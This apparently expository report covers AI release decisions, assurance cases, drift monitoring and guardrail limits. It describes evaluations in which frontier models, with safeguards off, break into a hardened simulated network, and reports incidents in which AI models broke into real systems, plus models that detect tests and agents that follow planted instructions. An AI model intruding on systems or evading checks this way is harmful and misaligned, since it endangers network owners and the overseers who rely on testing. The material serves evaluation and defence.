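Some developers publish their weights on purpose, for good reasons. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building, and it can keep the same version for years. If a supplier runs the model over the internet instead, the supplier may change it at any time, and the hospital's test results would no longer apply. Researchers can examine an open model directly, as the backdoor scanner requires, without asking the developer's permission. Open models also help keep a few companies from controlling a widely used technology.

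In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, other software and closed models. They found that studies of misuse often left out this comparison. That year, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

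Marginal risk is the right measure, and it depends on the model. Releasing a model slightly better than those already available adds little danger, but the first open release of a model with a new and dangerous ability adds a lot and cannot be undone. Users can remove an open model's safety training with modest further training, and no company monitors it for misuse.

Publishing a model's weights ends their confidentiality, but users still need to know that they have the developer's version and that nobody has added a backdoor. Signatures, provenance records and safe file formats therefore matter as much for open models as for secret ones.

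### AISI's test of AI attackers

RAND's table is based on the assumption that skilled attacks take skilled people's time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) provides evidence that this assumption is becoming outdated. It describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

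The network represented a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. A security company helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The models started on a computer with network access but no account in the company's systems. AISI gave them the goal of gaining administrator control of the research zone, but no further help.

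EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs all attacked the same network. Twelve successes in 12 runs put its true success rate on that network above about 78%, with 95% confidence, but they don't measure how often it would succeed on other networks.

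*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI's caveats are substantial. It had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A router setup error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz also notes that one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked security updates from September onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

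Some of these differences could make a real network safer, and others could make it easier to attack. Most companies have old machines and careless users, which Zero Energy lacked. AISI also points out that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation by Irregular, was more reassuring, reporting that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, since Irregular used other targets and Zero Energy had the router error. In Irregular's detailed scores, GPT-6 Astra got 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, against 51% for Sol. AISI's test rewarded finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but required much less skill at avoiding detection, because nobody was responding to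 alerts.

### How strong defences must now be

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published a week before AISI's result, reports a marked rise since September in real attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the report's main conclusion that good security practice can prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, combining ready-made tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Their activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future tools may be quieter.

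*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker used stolen passwords to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. A second step, such as a code from a phone, would probably have stopped much of the attack.

The NCSC's view and AISI's result concern different attackers. The NCSC described incidents that victims had noticed, mostly the work of people with cheap tools. AISI tested two of the strongest models without their safeguards, a combination criminals can't readily get today. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the other 8.5%, and an attacker can try again or steal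 the weights. If an open model reaches the same ability, refusals will no longer be an obstacle.

The cost may matter more than the skill. An attack is worth attempting for money when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V the value of what the attacker would gain and c the cost. Suppose a team of experts would charge $50,000 for an attack with a 50% chance of success. Only a target worth more than $100,000 is worth their time. If a model can do the work for $168 and usually succeeds, a small clinic's records are worth stealing. Many organisations have been safe because nobody skilled could be bothered with them, and they will lose that protection first.

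The same calculation raises doubts about RAND's security levels. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs was about a sixth of the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur, yet the work was far beyond most amateurs. Zero Energy was not an AI company's secure storage, so the result doesn't show that any particular level has failed. But a developer who chose level 3 because only states could get past it should check whether that is still true.

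The NCSC changed its tone after the test. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk and connect fewer systems to the internet. This is consistent with its November advice. Fewer exposed systems, prompt updates and a second login step are all standard practice, and they remove easy routes for any attacker. But organisations now have less time to act, because a forgotten key that once went unnoticed for years may now be found within minutes.

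Standard practice can't remove weaknesses that nobody knows about, and the Astra models found a way through a network whose designers had tried to leave no weaknesses. An organisation with something valuable to protect should therefore assume that a capable attacker will get into some part of its network, and make sure that someone notices. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours when nobody tried to stop it. A hospital where staff check security alerts every hour, and can disconnect a machine at night, would have many chances to interrupt such an attack, while a hospital that reads its logs on Monday morning would have none if the attack began on Friday evening. ETSI's standard only recommends reading logs, so both hospitals would meet its requirement to keep them.

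## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

The people who decide whether to release an AI system usually have not run any of the tests themselves. A hospital board, a regulator or a company's chief executive receives the results and has to judge whether they are good enough.

The board starts by comparing each result with the acceptance criterion that the testers set beforehand. A result can meet the criterion, miss it, or be too uncertain to show either. Uncertain results are common at new sites, where testers have data on few patients, and a board can easily mistake one for a pass because nothing went visibly wrong.

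The board also has to compare the tested system with the one on offer, including the model version, instructions, filters and permitted tools. If the testers used an upload filter that the hospital's copy lacks, the security results do not apply until someone shows that the filter made no difference.

The board should express the residual risk in concrete terms, such as how many urgent patients a tool will probably miss in a year. It should also name the person who accepts that risk, and that person needs the authority to refuse it. A supplier cannot accept a risk on behalf of a hospital's patients.

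### Assurance cases

Engineers usually set out the reasoning for release in an assurance case, which links claims, evidence and argument as safety cases do in the rail and nuclear industries. For a hospital triage tool, the main claim might be that the tool is safe enough to sort adults arriving at one emergency department. Narrower claims support it: the tool recognises nearly all urgent patients, an intruder cannot change its answers, and nurses notice when it is wrong. The evidence for the first might be a test on last winter's patients, and the argument would explain why next year's patients should resemble them.

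The argument for release is often weaker than the evidence, because it may depend on an unstated assumption, for instance that a hospital will keep its present records software. A good reviewer looks for facts that would invalidate the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar form. Its main section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, is built on eight numbered claims, including that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low and that Anthropic has considered enough threats. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The numbering helps a reader who rejects one claim work out what else depends on it. But many of the verdicts are phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to say what result would contradict them.

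OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

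### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company offers three hospitals a triage tool that reads the notes and vital signs taken when a patient arrives, then marks the patient as urgent or able to wait. Before testing began, the company and the hospitals agreed that the tests had to show, with 95% confidence, that the tool recognises at least 90% of urgent patients at each hospital and in each of ten patient groups. They also agreed not to release the tool while any known weakness would let an intruder change its answers.

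| Evidence | Result | Lower limit (95% confidence) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 960 of 1,000 urgent patients recognised (96%) | 94.8% | Criterion met |
| New hospital B | 376 of 400 (94%) | 91.7% | Criterion met |
| New hospital C | 138 of 150 (92%) | 87.3% | Not shown: silent trial only |
| Weakest group: patients who need an interpreter, all hospitals | 80 of 100 (80%) | 72.3% | Criterion missed: nurses sort these patients without the tool |
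| Penetration test | An old supplier account lets an intruder change the cut-off for "urgent" | – | No use anywhere until the company closes the account and the testers confirm it |

Once the testers have confirmed the repair, the home hospital and hospital B can use the tool for patients who do not need an interpreter. Hospital C's 92% is above the criterion, but it comes from only 150 patients, so the true figure could be 88%. If the share stayed at 92%, hospital C would need about 650 urgent patients to show that the tool meets the criterion.

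Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result, although the weakest of ten groups will often look worse than it is because bad luck is partly why it came last. A tool that truly recognised 90% of these patients would do this badly in a group of 100 only about once in 500 tests.

If the home hospital sees 2,000 urgent patients a year, the tool would miss about 80 of them at the tested rate, and the true number could plausibly be as high as 104. The hospital's medical director has to decide whether to accept that risk, and needs to know how many of the same patients the nurses would miss without the tool.

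### How the same evidence can lead to a bad decision

Across all three hospitals, the invented tool recognised 1,474 of 1,550 urgent patients, or 95.1%. A board that saw only this average would approve the tool for everyone. The tool misses one in five patients who need an interpreter, but they make up only about 6% of the total, too few to lower the average much.

The company might also propose lowering the criterion to 85%, which hospital C's result would meet. It could probably find a plausible reason, since few people can say why 90% is right and 85% is wrong. Excluding patients who need an interpreter would instead keep the criterion at 90% and narrow the claim to the remaining patients, but the excluded patients would lose any benefit the tool would have brought them.

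Sometimes a criterion does need correcting. In May and July 2026 Anthropic revised two of the capability thresholds in its safety policy, one for new chemical and biological weapons and one for automated AI research. It said the new wording of the first fits the threat better and the second had proved hard to define in practice. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of each version, so anyone can see what changed. But the company that writes the thresholds also wants to release the model, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it changed a threshold to correct it or to make release easier.

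The system in use can also differ from the one the developer assessed. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months, and it lowered its February verdict as a result. Even if the filters worked well, tests of them provide no evidence about conversations that bypass them.

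### Releasing a system in stages

A board can also approve a narrower use, add human review or run a limited trial. A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 combines all three. In it, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The app examines photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

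ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week, until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

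The app can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It offers creams and other topical products but no pills, and it does not treat severe acne. A mistake is therefore unlikely to do lasting harm, although it could delay the right treatment for a patient whose rash is not acne.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, the physician would disagree about four times in the first 100 patients. Some of those disagreements may be over two equally good creams, so the number of serious errors matters more. If the reviewers find none in 500 patients, the 3/n rule puts the serious error rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no serious errors in the first 500 patients.

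Rare errors will therefore probably first appear when physicians check only a sample. In Utah's earlier pilot, for example, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, the sample would include, on average, only one of the ten errors in every 10,000 renewals. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner.

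In these accounts, supervision loosens after a set number of patients or prescriptions. A pilot also needs a stopping criterion, set in advance like its other acceptance criteria. Otherwise the 101st patient gets less protection regardless of how the first 100 fared.

People disagree about who may accept the risk. Utah's AI office can relax a state rule for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot and to how late they had learned of it. Nolla consulted the board before its own launch. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewals are not low-risk paperwork, because someone has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed or a blood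 test is overdue. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### How frontier developers tie release to security

Unlike a hospital's triage tool, which is used for one task, a leading language model has millions of users with different purposes. Developers of such models therefore tie their release decisions to what the model could help someone do. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies set capability thresholds and require stronger protection for a model that reaches one.

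OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

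The Critical threshold had its first real use that summer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model Astra. It tightened security before it had complete evidence, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. The measures, listed in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), were also a response to the breach of Hugging Face by another of its models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Work involving Astra now requires OpenAI's strictest isolation from the internet and other networks. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30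 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates what the company promises from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that any developer have security at roughly RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop states' routine operations. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing standard, which is close to level 3. The company can therefore release such a model without reaching the security level it recommends.

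According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads with a model that could automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

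Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) also uses capability levels. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a model can be broadly released. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version's stricter security standard but criticises its thin governance section and reliance on internal judgement.

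That criticism applies to all three companies. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. These people know the models better than outsiders do, but they are also responsible for the company's revenue.

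### What outside testers add

Outside testers bring methods that the developer's staff may not have thought of, and they have less reason to hope for a pass. They can also disclose what they find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revisits three break-ins by the company's models, which it had reported on 30 July. Five days after that report, AISI disclosed the incident from its own cyber evaluation, which involved Claude Mythos 5, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to learn about it.

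Outside testing has its own risks. Anthropic's three incidents began in another company's test environment, where a configuration error gave the models internet access. The models in all four incidents were running without their cyber safeguards, so the results show what they might do without those safeguards but provide little evidence about the product that customers get. A release decision needs tests both with and without the safeguards.

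Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model can automate AI research, though its trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. They have 30 days to comment, starting about when the board gets the report, so the company may make its decision before they comment. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

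These reviews are better than none, and a developer that invites them risks embarrassment. But if the reviewer can only comment, the developer still decides whether to release the model. A hospital or government buying the model can give the reviewer's findings more weight by making its purchase conditional on them.

### What delay costs

Strict conditions can harm people by keeping them from a system that is better than what they have now. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, makes this case for the acne app, which he says can help people who would otherwise wait a long time for care or go without it.

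In the triage example, suppose nurses without the tool miss 8% of urgent patients, twice the tool's rate at the home hospital. Each month of delay there would then mean about seven more missed patients. A board that asks for another year of tests should count those 80 or so additional missed patients as harm caused by the delay.

The main reply is that every copy of a widely used tool makes the same errors, whereas nurses at different hospitals make different ones, and one bad update can reach every copy overnight. If 200 hospitals like the home hospital used the tool, it would prevent 16,000 misses in a normal year. If an intruder changed the cut-off so that the tool marked everyone as able to wait, and staff followed it, the added misses would cancel out that year's benefit in about 15 days. Staff would surely notice sooner. A subtler change that raised the miss rate from 4% to 12% would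 take about six months to do the same damage, but it is much more likely to go unnoticed for that long.

Whether the reply justifies a delay therefore depends on what the hospitals would be waiting for. Closing the old supplier account might take a few days and would remove an easy way to cause the worst case. At hospital C, the best estimate for the tool is 92%, the same as for the nurses, so no one can yet show that a silent trial there would leave patients worse off. Once the account is closed, another year of tests at the home hospital would be much harder to defend.

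For frontier developers, the objection also involves competition. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, and a rival without such monitoring avoids this extra computation. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is somewhat persuasive when rivals are close behind, but nobody would pause if every developer relied on it. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

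## Keeping a deployed system reliable and secure

Changes after deployment can make the tests used to approve an AI system irrelevant without anyone noticing. A medical director may approve a triage tool based on tests with one winter's patients. By the next winter, the hospital may have new records software, more elderly patients, and nurses who have learned which words in a note make the tool mark someone as urgent. The supplier may have replaced the model, and attackers will have had a year to study the tool.

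*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, gives further reasons to keep measuring after release. Controlled tests cannot include all the ways people use a system. A model may respond differently to the same input, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The experts at the workshops agreed that monitoring is necessary, but many complained that there are no trusted standards for it.

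### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. The simplest way to look for it is to compare recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from the data used in testing. Banks do this with models that score loan applicants, because they can't wait for the outcomes. If a bank counts customers as in default when they miss three payments in 12 months, it needs a year to find out whether its predictions were right.

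The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) review in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. An analyst sorts the inputs into bins, such as age bands, and calculates

PSI = sum over all bins j of (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

where q_j is the share of the reference sample in bin j and P_j is the share of recent inputs in the same bin. Suppose half the patients in the X-ray software's reference sample were under 65, and this month 70% are. The index is

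(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. As a rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. A value of 0.17 is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not an emergency.

The rule ignores sample size. If nothing has changed, a group of 20 patients will still split 70/30 or more unevenly about 12% of the time by chance. This would almost never happen in a group of 200, yet a 70/30 split gives an index of 0.17 in both cases.

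Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which each day's data came from the reference sample itself, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days when a day's batch had 50 records, and on 29 days when it had 100. From 250 records upwards there were almost no alarms. With k bins, m recent inputs and a much larger reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about (k − 1)/m, which is 0.18 for ten bins and 50 records. Singh's data also had 14 features, and any of them could cross the threshold. A small clinic should therefore pool several days or weeks of patients before it calculates the PSI, though it will then take longer to notice a real change.

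Conventional significance tests have the opposite problem with large samples, where they can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The change is statistically significant, but few bankers would care about it, and the PSI is only 0.0001.

A monitor therefore needs two thresholds. The first shows whether a change is larger than chance alone would usually produce. To set it, the analyst can repeatedly simulate samples of the right size from the reference proportions and find the index value that only 5% of them exceed. The second shows whether the change is large enough to matter, and it depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

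### Why input drift does not measure performance

A model's inputs can change a great deal with little effect on its accuracy. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that examined the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 conditions it was trained to recognise, hardly changed.

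*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a similar result for fraud detection. Between 54% and 70% of 376 features shifted in each of four later periods, but there was no statistically significant drop in performance. A model may give little weight to the features that changed, or it may handle the new cases as well as the old ones.

An average can also hide a real decline. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the hospital sites patients came from, overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. In 2020, a doctor could have learned little from a stable average about how the software handled a disease that was not in its training data.

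A steady index doesn't prove that performance has held up either. Suppose a new virus makes mild fever in young adults a sign of serious illness. The triage tool may receive similar notes and temperatures to before, but the right answer for some of those patients has changed. This is called concept shift, and no calculation based on the inputs alone can detect it if the inputs stay the same. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), every measure that didn't use outcomes showed exactly zero change in such cases. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between one input and the outcome. Standard monitors raised a few alarms, but they had also raised some before the link changed, and the alarms did not track the size of the drift.

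The PSI can even miss changes in the inputs, because analysts usually calculate it for one feature at a time. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65, and half of all X-rays come from a portable machine, independently of age. If the hospital starts using the portable machine for every patient over 65 and for nobody else, both shares are still one half and both indices are zero, even though the software now receives only portable images of older patients.

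Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only harmful drift. Their method creates many slightly different versions of a model that are all plausible given the training data. It records how strongly any version disagrees with the main model on familiar inputs, then raises an alarm if new inputs cause unusually strong disagreement. Disagreement about an input suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. They prove that the method works under certain assumptions about the shift, but it can't detect a pure concept shift because it too uses only the inputs.

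### Checking outcomes and finding the cause

Only outcomes can show whether the system is still accurate, but they take time to collect and are hard to interpret in small numbers. If a bank lends to 100 people with an average predicted default risk of 5%, it expects five defaults. Even if the predicted risks are exactly right, there is about a 6% chance of nine or more.

A hospital can get answers sooner by asking radiologists to read a random sample of the X-rays the software has analysed each month. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when such expensive checks are needed. That saves money, but alarms shouldn't be the only trigger, since some harmful changes don't set them off. The study's detector also needed a lot of data. With 500 images, it never detected a simulated increase in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it did so only when the increase reached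 40%. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

When an alarm goes off, the first step is to find the cause. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone for advertising purposes. The model then rates every customer as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The sensible fix is to stop counting those enquiries. Retraining the model before anyone understood the problem could have made matters worse.

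If the cause is real, the operator can restrict the system to cases it still handles well, retrain it or withdraw it. The operator should decide beforehand who has authority to suspend it. Otherwise a nurse who notices on a Saturday that a triage tool is missing urgent patients may have to wait until Monday for someone to switch it off.

### The security routine

Security work after release starts with logs. A useful log entry for an AI agent records the time, the versions of the model and its instructions, what the agent read and answered, and every action it took. Without these versions, an investigator may be unable to reproduce the failure. Rao and colleagues note that the parts of an AI system often run on separate machines, which makes their logs hard to combine. The logs may also contain private information, so a hospital, for example, has to protect them as carefully as its patient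 records.

Operators should also record ordinary use, because they cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how much the system was used. Lin and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, warn that this usage figure may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start.

Outside researchers find many flaws that a developer's own staff miss. To make use of their findings, the developer needs a public address for reports, a promise not to sue people who follow its rules, and staff who can reproduce the reported flaws. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional software flaw. This uncertainty can delay reports, which can affect other companies too, because attackers who find a weakness in one system soon try it on others.

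Repairing a model is harder than repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and replace them. Within hours, a developer can add a filter that blocks a reported attack, but a reworded version may get past it. Retraining takes longer and can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. After either repair, testers should try variations of the attack, as well as legitimate requests to check that the repair doesn't block them.

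If an update causes problems, the operator may be able to roll back to the previous version. This requires keeping the old model's instructions, filters and settings as well, since nobody has tested the old model with the new filters. The previous version may also contain the weakness that the update removed. The hospital would then have to choose between an updated tool that misses patients and an old one that an intruder can manipulate, so it needs nurses who can still do the job without either.

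Some laws require AI companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. The EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days, or ten if someone has died. California gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Rao and colleagues found that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents beyond what the law requires, that public databases use different criteria, and that cases in the news get much of the attention. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

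### Retesting and planned updates

After every change, the developer should repeat the tests whose results the change could affect. With a new filter, the developer should test security again and check that the system still handles ordinary requests properly. Replacing the model means repeating nearly all the tests, including those of robustness to new scanners or patients, because a model that performs better on average may perform worse for some of them.

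Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass testing by luck. Reusing the same test images increases this risk, because developers gradually learn what works on those images. Each version needs some new test cases, and its results in actual use should count as further evidence.

Regulators have to decide which updates need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The manufacturer does not need to make a new submission for each change listed in the plan, but some modifications still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in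 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

The manufacturer of the X-ray software might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan could require the retrained version to miss fewer than 1% of tumours on fresh images from each scanner and to perform no worse than before on the old scanners. If it fails, the previous version would stay in use. Reading children's X-rays would be a new use, so the manufacturer should not expect a plan about scanners to cover it.

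The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A change that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment. The main benefit of both approaches is that the developer has to set the acceptance criteria before it knows how the update performs. Neither helps much with changes nobody foresaw, such as a new disease.

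### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, it said, supports continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, concerns guardrails, the filters, rules and other controls meant to stop a model from responding to forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), published in IEEE Security & Privacy, Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) described the result similarly.

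The argument builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 discovery that a consistent set of rules for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unprovable, and uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin about the length of computer programs. Vassilev's preprint (2025) gives the full proof, first for an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length.

Take a policy that blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. Also take a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, consider the statement

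T(x, n): every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. For any n, some of these statements are true. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so together they cannot output infinitely many.
2. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of T(x, n) for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
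3. This search program can be much shorter than n bits. Only the number n varies, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the total is about 10,015.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would output a prompt that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can output. This is impossible, so the checker never accepts a proof of T(x, 20,000) for any x, even though infinitely many of these statements are true.

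This is a sound argument about what a checker can prove, provided a program can list the blocked prompts, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and a filter can check whether x breaks the policy without using that length. In fact, the preprint takes x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".

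The conclusion is false as stated. A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite set of guardrails with a single rule, and no hostile prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem does not require the system to be useful. A less extreme counterexample is a hospital information service that accepts only 50 questions, which staff have checked in advance.

The preprint also gives a version of the theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts up to a certain length. The number of blocked prompts is then finite, so short programs might be able to output all of them. In that case, the preprint says, the checker accepts no proof of T and the theorem holds. But T is then false, so the checker is right to accept no proof of it. The theorem was supposed to give a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and this case does not provide one.

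A different theorem might come closer to what NIST wants. On an ideal system with unlimited time, no filter could both block every harmful request and let through every harmless one. A prompt could contain a program and ask for its output, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can predict what every program will do. But a real filter can refuse whatever it cannot judge, though this makes it less useful, and real systems limit how long a program may run.

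No published reply to Vassilev's proof seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### The case for monitoring without the theorem

NIST advises red teams to keep searching for new hostile prompts, developers to keep updating their guardrails against the ones found, and operators to limit the damage from a successful attack and recover quickly. This advice is good, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

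Vassilev's theorem, even if valid, would give only limited support to the case for monitoring and updating deployed systems. Vassilev counts monitoring and logging among the guardrails, so a proof that every set of guardrails has a gap would apply to monitors too. Updating wouldn't remove the gap, because a finite set of rules is still finite after another rule is added. Vassilev accepts this and defends updating on economic grounds, because it can make new attacks too expensive to find.

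The better support comes from experience. Tramèr and colleagues weakened all 13 published defences they attacked, and in tests, AI agents still follow some planted instructions. The LiteLLM attack reached companies through software that had been safe the week before. These cases don't prove that every future defence will fail, but they give developers good reason not to assume that their own will hold.

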